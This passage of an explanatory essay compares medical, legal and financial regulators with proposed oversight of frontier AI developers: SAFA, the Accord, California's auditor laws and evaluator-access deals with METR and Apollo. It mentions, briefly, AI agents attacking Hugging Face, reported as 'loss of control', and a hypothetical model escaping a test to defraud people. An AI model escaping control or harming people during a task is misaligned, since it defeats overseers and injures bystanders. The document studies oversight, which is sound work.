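Today the company's own staff investigate. They may ask an external evaluator or the Commerce Department's testing centre for a second opinion, but nobody can require them to. The chief executive usually decides. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. Since September 2024, a committee of OpenAI's board has been able to delay a release, which is the closest thing the company has to an appeal. The external auditor under the Accord would check whether the company's controls work, but would not decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

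If the head of safety loses the argument, she can go to the board, resign or contact the authorities. In California the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This does separate investigation from adjudication, but the lawsuit would probably come after the release, and the court would apply a rule that the company wrote. The framework may also be vague enough to allow either reading of the test.

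The company's lobbying gives it another reason to avoid a cautious answer. If its policy staff are telling Congress that voluntary safeguards are working and that a licensing law would be excessive, a decision that the model is dangerous would give the law's supporters their best argument. This could sway even an honest chief executive, because the result is so ambiguous that a small preference could settle the question.

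### The same decision with the functions separated

In the separated version, the company still tests its own model, because it knows the model best. But when a result falls close to the threshold, the company has to notify an outside investigator, which might be a government testing centre or an accredited evaluator. The investigator's own staff repeat the test, perhaps with 200 volunteers. If the investigator agrees with the company, the matter ends, just as most complaints about doctors never reach a tribunal.

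If the investigator and the company disagree, a panel of three decides. It might have a legally qualified chair, a specialist in biological weapons and a machine-learning researcher, none of whom works for a developer or holds shares in one. The investigator argues that the company should add the safeguards before release, and the company argues that it need not. The panel can allow the release, allow it on conditions or hold the model back, and it publishes its reasons without the details that would help an attacker. Either side can appeal to a court, but only on limited grounds, such as an unfair hearing or an unreasonable decision. The industry's trade association can argue in public about where the threshold should be, but it has no role in the case.

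A panel could not remove the scientific doubt, but it could apply a rule about which side the doubt counts against. Until 2008 the GMC had to prove its allegations beyond reasonable doubt, and since then it has only had to show that they are more likely than not. For AI, the choice is whether the investigator must show that the model is dangerous or the company must show that it is not. Anthropic took on the burden of proof when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, but a company that writes its own rules can shift the burden back when a rival is about to release a model.

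FINRA, which regulates American brokers, offers a partial model. One department brings disciplinary cases, and panels run by a separate office hear them. The panels usually include people from the industry, but a broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and finally to a federal court, where the judges have no connection with the industry. A separate trade association does the industry's lobbying.

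Governments are dividing investigation and decisions on penalties differently. Australia's plan, as Piper Alderman describes it, does not specify who would decide on penalties, though Australian regulators commonly have to ask a court to impose large ones. In the European Union, the Commission both investigates AI developers and fines them, but the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fines.

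### What SAFA and the Accord lack

To run the separated version, SAFA or the companies that signed the Accord would need several things that neither arrangement has so far:

- **A common threshold.** The panel needs a rule that the accused company did not write, and neither SAFA nor the Accord has one yet.
- **Power to stop a release while the case is open.** Otherwise the company can make the hearing pointless by releasing the model.
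- **Judges whom the developers do not choose.** SAFA's founders are discussing its leaders themselves. According to 李, the candidates for scientific adviser include Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's testing centre. He may be an excellent choice on expertise, but he would have to give up other roles to be independent of the companies and the government.
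- **Someone besides the company who can start a case or appeal.** In medicine the GMC and the PSA can challenge a lenient decision. Under the Accord nobody outside the company can.
- **A rule against lobbying.** The three companies have not said publicly whether SAFA would campaign on legislation. If it did, it would repeat the Law Society's old conflict of interest.

It is hard to decide who should appoint the judges, because taking the power from the companies usually means giving it to the government. Boon describes how Israel's lawyers defeated a justice minister's attempt to take over appointments to their disciplinary committees, although the bar's own appointments were often blatantly political. An American president could use a panel he appointed to help get a favoured company's model released or a critic's model delayed. Fixed terms and appointment by judges, as with the solicitors'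 tribunal, would reduce this risk.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has opposed industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and his company thinks each developer should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta's approach avoids the kind of cartel that Cohere's Aidan Gomez complained of, but it lets the people with the most to gain from a disputed release decide on it. An independent panel would address the cartel concern better than SAFA does, because no competitor would judge a rival's model.

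### The cost in speed and expertise

Separation is slow. Fourteen months passed between the tribunal's decision on Bawa-Garba and the Court of Appeal's. Developers replace their largest models faster than that, so a company could win such an appeal after its model was already obsolete. The GMC also spends more than £56 million of its £171.5 million annual budget on assessing doctors' fitness to practise, according to Mondaq, although most of that pays for investigation rather than the separate tribunal.

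Medicine has a partial answer to the delay. A tribunal can suspend a doctor for up to 18 months while the GMC investigates, without first deciding whether the allegations are true. An AI panel could order a short hold on a model's release, hear the case within the 30 days that the voluntary federal testing scheme already allows, and leave any longer argument for afterwards. A wrongful hold might cost the company millions of dollars in sales, but if the company publishes the model's weights, a release may be impossible to reverse because anyone can copy them. The case for a compulsory hold is therefore stronger for open models than for those a company runs on its own computers and can withdraw.

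The shortage of experts affects investigation more than adjudication. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt whether the Commerce Department's centre has the money and technical skill to examine the newest models. A panel of judges needs less of both, since it weighs evidence from each side's specialists and does not run the tests. Few companies train frontier models, so three part-time members might handle every disputed release in a year. But a panel that relies on the two sides' evidence will tend to favour the side that can afford better experts, which will usually be the developer unless the investigator has its own computing power and staff.

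Separation could also make the companies' own staff less candid. An engineer who knows that an investigator may use her doubts as evidence in a hearing has a reason not to write them down, and the Williams panel feared that doctors were leaving theirs unwritten for the same reason. A developer can reduce this risk by promising not to punish staff who raise concerns, and an overseer can treat a promptly reported problem more leniently than a concealed one, but neither step removes the risk. Under self-judgement, though, the chief executive can release the model even if the engineer has written down every doubt.

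## Bodies that supervise the regulators

An independent investigator or tribunal can be slow, lenient or badly run, so Britain has bodies that supervise the regulators of health workers and lawyers. In the United States, the SEC similarly supervises FINRA, the brokers' regulator. SAFA's founders, however, plan to start without a supervisor.

### The Professional Standards Authority

The PSA grew out of the council that Parliament created after the Bristol scandal. It now oversees ten regulators, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), and they fund it through a levy of a few pounds a year per practitioner.

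Every year the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) judges each regulator against its Standards of Good Regulation, which numbered 18 until this summer, and marks each standard "met" or "not met". It normally carries out a full review every three years, with shorter checks in between. In 2025/26 the regulators met 89% of the standards on average, and three of the ten met them all, according to the PSA's *The year in statistics*. The other seven all failed the standard on handling cases against practitioners quickly enough.

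If a regulator does not improve, the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) can take its concerns to ministers and Parliament. The PSA's *Reviewing the regulators* records that it did so six times in 2025/26. But the PSA cannot fine a regulator, replace its council or take over its work. The 2002 Act lets the PSA direct a regulator to change its rules, but only with Parliament's approval, and it appears never to have used this power.

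The PSA has a stronger power over individual cases. When a regulator's panel finishes a case, the PSA reads the decision. If the outcome looks too lenient, staff examine the evidence in detail, and a case meeting decides whether the outcome was enough to protect the public. If not, the PSA can refer the case to the High Court, or to the equivalent court in Scotland or Northern Ireland, under section 29 of the 2002 Act. In 2025/26 it carried out 93 detailed reviews, held 46 case meetings and referred 35 cases to court.

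Because the PSA sees the decisions of all ten regulators, it can notice patterns that one regulator might miss. Sexual misconduct cases made up 11% of its appeals in 2021/22, 33% in both 2023/24 and 2024/25, and 26% (nine of 35) in 2025/26 (Professional Standards Authority, 2026). In September the PSA published advice to regulators on handling such cases.

Judges do not always agree with the PSA. After a tribunal suspended a consultant surgeon, James Gilbert, for eight months, the PSA and the GMC both appealed. A High Court judge found two more allegations proved and raised the suspension to 12 months. The two bodies appealed again to have Gilbert struck off, but the Court of Appeal ruled against them in early 2026, according to the law firm Capsticks' *Professional Standards Authority update* (2026).

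Capsticks' *Professional Standards Authority* (2026) describes another case, in which the PSA argued that a tribunal should have struck off a Dr Hughes instead of imposing a one-year suspension, while the GMC stayed neutral. In the dispute over the GMC's own right of appeal, this supports the medical organisations that want to leave all such appeals to the PSA, because it shows that the PSA sometimes acts when the GMC won't.

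Section 29 covers only cases that a panel has decided. If GMC staff close a complaint at the first reading, as they do with many, the PSA cannot take that decision to court. It can only sample closed cases in its reviews and criticise what it finds.

### The nurses' regulator

The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) had 867,265 people on its register at the end of 2025 (Professional Standards Authority, *Periodic Review*, 2026). In February 2026 one of its staff raised concerns about how it vetted applicants. The NMC had to review 18,060 applications from a 12-year period and found 15 people on the register whom it should have barred because of criminal convictions or health problems (*Scandal-hit nursing regulator still failing to address problems*, The Independent, reposted by Newswav).

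Fifteen is only about one application in 1,200, but keeping unsafe people off the register is one of the main purposes of the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC). The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) had reviewed the NMC throughout those 12 years without exposing the lapse. Its *Nursing and Midwifery Council Performance Review* notes that the NMC told the PSA of a significant problem with registration that same February. A supervisor that mainly examines a regulator's procedures and a sample of its files can easily fail to notice that staff are not making a check.

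The PSA did spot other problems but could not make the NMC fix them. In its 2023/24 review, it warned that the NMC relied too much on universities' own reports about their nursing courses, without checking them. By the next review this had led to trouble at Southampton Solent University, and the PSA found that the NMC had taken "very limited action".

The NMC's scores also fell. In 2023/24 it met 11 of the 18 standards, only the second time any regulator had missed so many (Nursing in Practice). The PSA had delayed that report to include the findings of independent reviews of the NMC's culture, so it was partly following other people's investigations. The PSA then carried out an extra full review, covering 2025, in which the NMC met nine standards. The lower scores may partly reflect closer inspection, but the PSA also found no evidence of "substantial and sustained improvement" (Healthcare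 Management, *No evidence of substantial and sustained improvement found at NMC*). The nurses' union, the Royal College of Nursing, said that "time and patience have run out" (RCN).

### The Legal Services Board

The Legal Services Board has more power over legal regulators than the PSA has over health regulators. A regulator that wants to change its rules must apply to the Board, which can refuse if the change would harm the public interest or the objectives in the Legal Services Act. In 2014 most solicitors' firms had to carry at least £2 million of insurance against claims by clients. The SRA applied to lower the minimum to £500,000, and the Board refused.

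If a regulator performs badly, the Board can set it targets, censure it publicly, give it binding directions and, in the end, fine it. It can also recommend that the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, take away the regulator's authority. The Board also issues policy statements, including a new one on what it expects regulators to do about lawyers' ethics (Legal Services Board, 2026). The Board's work costs around £5 million a year, which lawyers pay through their regulators.

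The Board cannot discipline a solicitor or decide a client's complaint. It also has no power like the one in section 29, so it has to leave appeals against lenient decisions to the SRA.

These powers did not prevent the collapse of Axiom Ince, a law firm that grew quickly by buying troubled rivals. In 2023 the SRA discovered that more than £60 million of clients' money was missing and closed the firm that October. The Board commissioned an independent review, which concluded in 2024 that the SRA had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently. The Board then began enforcement action against the SRA.

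The review was thorough and the Board's response was firmer than anything the PSA could have done about the NMC, but both came after the clients' money had gone. The Board supervises regulators, not law firms, so it depended on the SRA to notice the danger. A supervisor of AI evaluators would depend on them in the same way. If an evaluator overlooked a dangerous capability, the supervisor would probably learn of the mistake from an accident or an employee.

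### The SEC and FINRA

FINRA writes rules for American brokers and inspects and disciplines them, and the SEC supervises all of this work. To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide but can extend the process to 240 days. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself, remove its officers for serious failures and, as a last resort, cancel FINRA's registration.

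When a broker appeals to the SEC against a FINRA penalty, the SEC can uphold, reduce or cancel it but cannot increase it. These appeals mainly protect brokers from harsh penalties, whereas the PSA's court referrals protect the public from lenient ones. If the SEC thinks FINRA has been too lenient, it has to bring its own case against the broker.

The SEC has been slow too. In 1994 two finance researchers, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted certain prices for many leading shares, which kept customers' trading costs high. In 1996 the SEC censured the National Association of Securities Dealers, which later became part of FINRA, for failing to police those dealers, and the association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The SEC could force an expensive reform, which the PSA could not have done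 with the NMC, but outsiders had to find the problem first.

The SEC's independence has also become less certain. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the SEC, to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. An agency supervising SAFA could therefore bring political pressure as well as public accountability.

### What SAFA would be missing

Stan describes SAFA as based on FINRA, but almost everything that makes FINRA accountable comes from the SEC. If SAFA required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and its members later wanted 30 days, SAFA's board could approve the change quickly without explaining why. FINRA would have to publish a change like that and persuade the SEC to accept it.

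| Power | PSA over health regulators | LSB over legal regulators | SEC over FINRA | Anyone over SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a rule change | No; the Privy Council approves the main rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review performance | Yes, every year, in public | Yes, in public | Yes, by inspection | No |
| Challenge a lenient decision | Yes, in court | No | No, but it can bring its own case against the broker | No |
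| Reduce a harsh penalty | No; the practitioner appeals to a court | No | Yes | No |
| Give orders to the regulator or punish it | Almost none | Yes, including fines | Yes | No |
| End the regulator's authority | No; Parliament would have to | By recommendation to the Lord Chancellor | Yes | No |

SAFA would also have less power over its members. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, so a broker cannot escape a penalty by resigning. A developer, by contrast, could leave SAFA and keep selling its models.

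The lack of a supervisor creates two legal problems. Competitors that agree to delay their products or share information may break antitrust law. Courts have given stock exchanges some protection because the SEC supervises them, but SAFA would have no such supervisor. American courts are also wary of private bodies that use public power without supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the expulsion. If Congress made SAFA's decisions binding, it would probably have to have an agency supervise them.

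A lighter form of supervision would not need compulsory membership. The PSA accredits 28 voluntary registers, which cover 135,000 practitioners such as counsellors, whose jobs anyone can legally do. A register that stops meeting the PSA's standards can lose its accreditation. A government could accredit SAFA in a similar way. This would give outsiders a reason to trust SAFA's certificates, but a developer that didn't need customers' trust, or already had it, could ignore them.

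### Private regulators under licence

Some writers on AI policy want governments to license private regulators and then supervise them. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked briefly in the Trump White House, makes the most detailed case in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He doubts that one central government regulator could adapt fast enough. He would let several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods, compete to oversee developers.

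Joining would be voluntary, but a developer that met its chosen body's standards would get legal protection. People harmed by a customer's misuse of a model could no longer sue the developer for damages, unless the developer had been reckless or deceitful. Ball compares AI with electricity and telephones. If a fraudster uses a phone to cheat thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company.

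The analogy is weaker than Ball suggests. A phone company carries a fraudster's words but doesn't help write them, while a model may do much of the fraudster's work. A developer can also train its model to refuse, which gives it more control over misuse than an electricity company has. Ball accepts that a developer should pay if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people. His legal shield would therefore not protect OpenAI or Anthropic over break-ins like those of 2026, so such break-ins would give them less of a reason to join.

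In Ball's scheme, a government commission would license the private bodies, audit them periodically and revoke the licence of any that ignored a developer's violations. This is meta-regulation with stronger sanctions than the PSA has. But revoking a body's licence would jeopardise the legal protection of every developer it had certified. The commission might hesitate if the body had certified three of the six companies that signed the Accord, just as the authorities had reason to hesitate over sanctioning the big audit firms after Arthur Andersen collapsed.

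The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a compulsory version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the results they wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could deliver them. Every company in the regulated market would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and governments would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that fell short.

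A maximum accident rate would work well for self-driving cars, where a government can count crashes per million miles. It would mean little for engineered pandemics, because a careless regulator would have the same record as a careful one until a pandemic happened. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires the expertise that private regulation was supposed to supply.

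### California's two laws

California's SB 813 began with an idea much like Ball's, and its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow. Early versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required the state's Attorney General to designate private regulatory organisations for three years at a time. These organisations would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. Certification would have given developers a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. A later version reduced the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to disprove.

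Legislators then removed the legal protection and replaced the Attorney General with a new state commission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written minimum standards for checking that AI systems complied with state law, and more demanding standards for advanced safety. The final version also dropped the commission.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency, a department under the governor, to decide by 1 January 2028 how an AI auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization" and to write procedures for suspending or ending that status. Grounds to consider include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. A developer may pay the organisation, but the payment cannot depend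 on the result.

No developer has to use one, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme "voluntary" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. If someone sues over harm from a model, the court can consider an audit, but the audit does not decide the case.

AB 1405, signed the same day, covers AI auditors more widely. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit in California without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it examines the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors must describe their methods, use people with the right skills, keep their records for ten years and turn down work where they have a conflict of interest. Anyone can report misconduct. The agency can then investigate, remove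 an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer it to the Attorney General.

The register resembles the one Parliament created for doctors in 1858, but it is easier to join. Doctors needed a recognised qualification, while AI auditors mainly have to supply information and pay a fee. The state does not endorse the auditors, and they send their reports to the company they audit, which does not have to publish them. An earlier draft would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit. The final law only forbids individual auditors to seek or accept such a job during the audit, so an auditor who waits until it ends risks less by favouring a client they hope to work for.

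Accountants answer to both the AI regulator and their older professional one. If the agency finds that a licensed accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates and reports back. The scheme may be expensive for a register. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year, and California will have few auditors to share it.

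It is also unclear how often the law will apply to frontier developers. California does not require them to hire an auditor, and the Accord is not state law. An audit under the Accord might still be covered if it examined controls that the state's transparency law requires, but the agency or a court will have to decide that.

### Choosing the most lenient supervisor

If companies can choose their supervisor, supervisors have a reason to be lenient. For example, before the financial crisis, an American lender could change its main federal regulator by changing its legal form, and the regulators depended on fees from the institutions they supervised. In March 2007 Countrywide, the largest American mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which already supervised Washington Mutual and IndyMac. All three were in serious trouble within 18 months, and IndyMac and Washington Mutual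 failed. Congress abolished the Office in 2010.

Countrywide made most of its risky loans before it switched regulators, so the new regulator did not cause its collapse. But the Office of Thrift Supervision had a strong reason to welcome a large new source of fees, and an AI supervisor would have an even stronger one. If three private bodies shared six developers equally, each would have two clients and could lose half its income by offending one. FINRA, by contrast, has thousands of member firms, and none of them can move to a competitor.

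| Scheme | Who approves the private body | Who can withdraw approval | What discourages choosing a lenient one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | A government commission | The commission | The body could lose its licence, and its clients their legal protection |
| Hadfield and Clark | The government | The government | Every licensed regulator must achieve the results the government sets |
| SB 813 | California's Government Operations Agency | The agency, under procedures due by 2028 | Independence criteria, and little legal reward for having an audit |
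| AB 1405 | The agency registers auditors but does not endorse them | The agency; for accountants, the accountancy board investigates | Rules on conflicts of interest and skills |
| SAFA, as reported | SAFA would certify auditors itself | Presumably SAFA | Nothing reported |

Ball's legal shield makes the problem worse, because a developer would get the same protection from the most lenient body as from the strictest. When California's legislators removed the shield, they reduced the temptation to choose a lenient body, but they also removed the main reason for a developer to hire a verification organisation. A developer might still want one to reassure customers or to help its defence in court. A respected organisation would be more useful than a lenient one for both purposes, provided customers and juries could tell them apart.

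English lawyers have a limited choice of regulator. A firm that mainly handles property sales can often choose between the SRA and the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, which regulates the occupation that broke the solicitors' monopoly. The LSB has to approve both regulators' rules, so neither can attract firms by abandoning a basic protection. The LSB has used this power, refusing to let the SRA cut firms' insurance. But Axiom Ince's clients lost their money through weak enforcement, which is much harder than rules for a supervisor to compare between regulators.

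A government could also assign each developer a supervisor, instead of letting developers choose, and change the assignment every few years. Developers would then gain nothing by looking for a lenient supervisor, and a new supervisor might find what the old one had missed. This would sacrifice some of the competition that Ball, Hadfield and Clark value, though the private bodies could still compete for the government's approval by showing that their tests found more problems.

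Neither Californian law assigns auditors, but SB 813 leaves the agency to write the criteria for verification organisations, so it could refuse one that depended too heavily on a single client. The agency must first consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the most about testing frontier models, but their employers will choose among the organisations that qualify.

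## Outside members, money and access to information

An organisation that California approves to check AI systems could still depend on the companies it checks. Reformers of the professions faced the same problem, because a regulator that is legally separate from a profession may still share its members' outlook, need their money or have only the information they choose to give it.

### Lay members on professional councils

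In 2009 ministers gave the GMC an appointed council, half of it lay, which ended both the medical majority and the elections. Ending the elections may have mattered more, because a doctor who needs other doctors' votes has a reason to promise them lower fees or gentler discipline. The council shrank from 24 members to 12 in 2013 and stayed half lay. Doctors kept a good deal of influence, and the council's first four chairs after the 2009 change were all doctors.

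Other reforms went further. The Legal Services Act requires the Legal Services Board to have a lay majority and a lay chair, and counts people as lay only if they have never been authorised lawyers. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act reserves exactly two of the five seats on the auditors' board for accountants. FINRA's by-laws require more public governors than industry governors.

There is little evidence on whether lay members change decisions. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (2010), by Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen, compares American state medical boards between 1993 and 2003. Boards that were larger, had more staff or were more independent of the state government disciplined doctors more often. Public oversight made no measurable difference. Doctors held most of the seats on these boards, so the study cannot show what a lay majority would do,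 and a board that disciplines more doctors does not necessarily protect patients better. But the result suggests a regulator gains more from extra staff than from a few outside members.

The British reforms do not settle whether outside members make a difference. The GMC lowered its standard of proof in 2008, months before its council's membership changed, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes on later decisions. The council also no longer judges individual doctors. The nurses' regulator has a half-lay council too, yet its results in the PSA's reviews have got worse. Part-time council members, whether lay or professional, get most of their information from papers the staff prepare.

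The case for lay members is strongest on questions that need no training, such as why a complaint has waited two years. A lay member of an AI oversight body probably could not judge a test of biological capabilities, but she could ask why the company released the model before the test had finished.

### Who counts as an outsider to AI

Parliament could define a lay person as someone without a professional qualification. AI development has no such qualification, and many of the people who can test a frontier model learned to do so while working for a developer. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that her colleagues include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also reports that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily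 on studying the risks of AI.

These two ties could bias an evaluator in opposite directions. Friends at a former employer might make it lenient, while a long-held belief that AI could be catastrophic might make it severe. METR's president, Chris Painter, has said that METR is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. But the public cannot appoint or remove METR's leaders, whereas ministers and Parliament can change the GMC's council.

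A rule as strict as the one for the Legal Services Board would exclude many of the people who know how to run the tests. Business Standard reports that METR was already struggling to hire enough researchers. A more practical rule would let former insiders run the tests but require that most members of the board that acts on the results have never worked for a developer.

Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body, with its independent majority on the board, would come closer to this. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reports that he wanted it to work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests that bear on national security. The body could also slow the industry if necessary, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. That decision would test the board most, because every developer would have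 money at stake. An independent majority could outvote them all, provided the developers did not choose its members.

Under the Accord, each company instead relies on an independent committee of its own board. Directors of an American company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Under Nasdaq's rules, for example, a director is not independent if the company has employed them in the past three years or, with some exceptions, paid them more than $120,000 in any 12 months of that period. These rules protect shareholders from managers, and they do not exclude a director who owns shares that would rise in value when a new model comes out.

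An independent director's security also depends on who can vote them out. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director who displeases him. Anthropic has gone further than its rivals to address this by letting a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose a majority of its directors. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules.

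A board committee has advantages over an outside body because it can call for any document and question any employee. But OpenAI's history shows that these formal powers may achieve little. In November 2023 its board, where outsiders held three of the six seats, dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within five days. Two of the three outside directors then left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

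### Who pays

Doctors must pay the GMC an annual fee or lose the right to practise. A single doctor therefore can't put pressure on the GMC by withholding money, but doctors acting together could, as the fee revolt of 1972 showed. Compulsory fees protect a regulator from individuals better than from an organised profession, and six AI companies could organise far more easily than thousands of doctors.

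The American auditors' board is better protected. Most of its money comes from the companies whose accounts the auditors check, which the law requires to pay in proportion to their market value. The audit firms it inspects supply only a small part of its budget, so they could do little harm by jointly refusing to pay.

When members fund a self-regulator voluntarily, an unhappy member can leave. In January 2011 Northern & Shell, which then published the Daily Express and the Daily Star, stopped paying towards the Press Complaints Commission. The Commission then stopped handling complaints about the publisher's newspapers, so their readers lost that protection.

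No one is required to fund external evaluators of AI. METR relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, with a small contract from the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It does not accept money from AI companies, or donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is a large sum for a non-profit, but donors can stop giving, whereas doctors must pay their regulator every year.

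METR applied the same policy when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, which it needed to analyse more than a thousand very long records of what the agents had done. An evaluator may therefore still depend on a company's resources even if it refuses payment.

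METR also needs the company's goodwill. Its investigators wrote in a footnote to their report that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, which the GMC never faced because a doctor cannot decline to be investigated.

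Other evaluators do accept developers' money. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, lists work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI paid it to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch uses to compare models. Epoch did not reveal OpenAI's support until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. An Epoch director said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose. Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated, but until the disclosure other researchers could not take its interest in the test into account.

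Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" in a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Congress could follow the model of the auditors' board by requiring every frontier developer to pay a fee into a common fund and letting a public body choose and pay the evaluators. A developer could not then cut an evaluator's income for reporting findings it disliked. Developers could still lobby Congress to cut the fee, but they would have to do so in public.

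### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) had already written in January that external evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. They added that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

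Anthropic acted first. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, organisations such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only organisation at the highest level.

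On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

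The table compares these arrangements with two earlier ones at OpenAI.

| Arrangement | People and time | What they could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss, 2025 | Not stated | The methods and results of certain tests, within a narrow scope | A post that OpenAI had to approve |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, July and August 2026 | Three people, six days on OpenAI's premises | More than 1,000 unredacted records, within dates that OpenAI set | Their own report, from which OpenAI could remove non-public information |
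| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Their own assessments, without prior approval and with limited redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
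| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six weeks | Selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Evaluators' freedom to publish has grown. METR (2025) disclosed that, under a nondisclosure agreement, it could not publish its post on gpt-oss, OpenAI's two open-weight models, without OpenAI's review and approval. A year later OpenAI could still redact METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, but METR could state whether the missing information mattered. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in what they had seen.

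Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This stops Apollo from publishing gossip. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test. If Apollo cannot find a document that proves this, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing, and OpenAI might then work out who had talked.

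OpenAI linked the four agreements to the Accord in a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements could well meet the Accord's loose terms. thezvi also reports that METR had wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including internal incidents, but that OpenAI agreed for now to let it study one large training run. How much METR will miss is unknown. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest that allegation in court, but a court can also order the company to produce documents, which no evaluator can do.

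Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently at the largest banks. Those inspectors have a legal right to see the books and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff learn more than visitors do, but they may also come to share the staff's views. In 2009 a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks. Three years later the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner posted to Goldman Sachs. She claimed that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding against the bank. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

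### Warnings from inside

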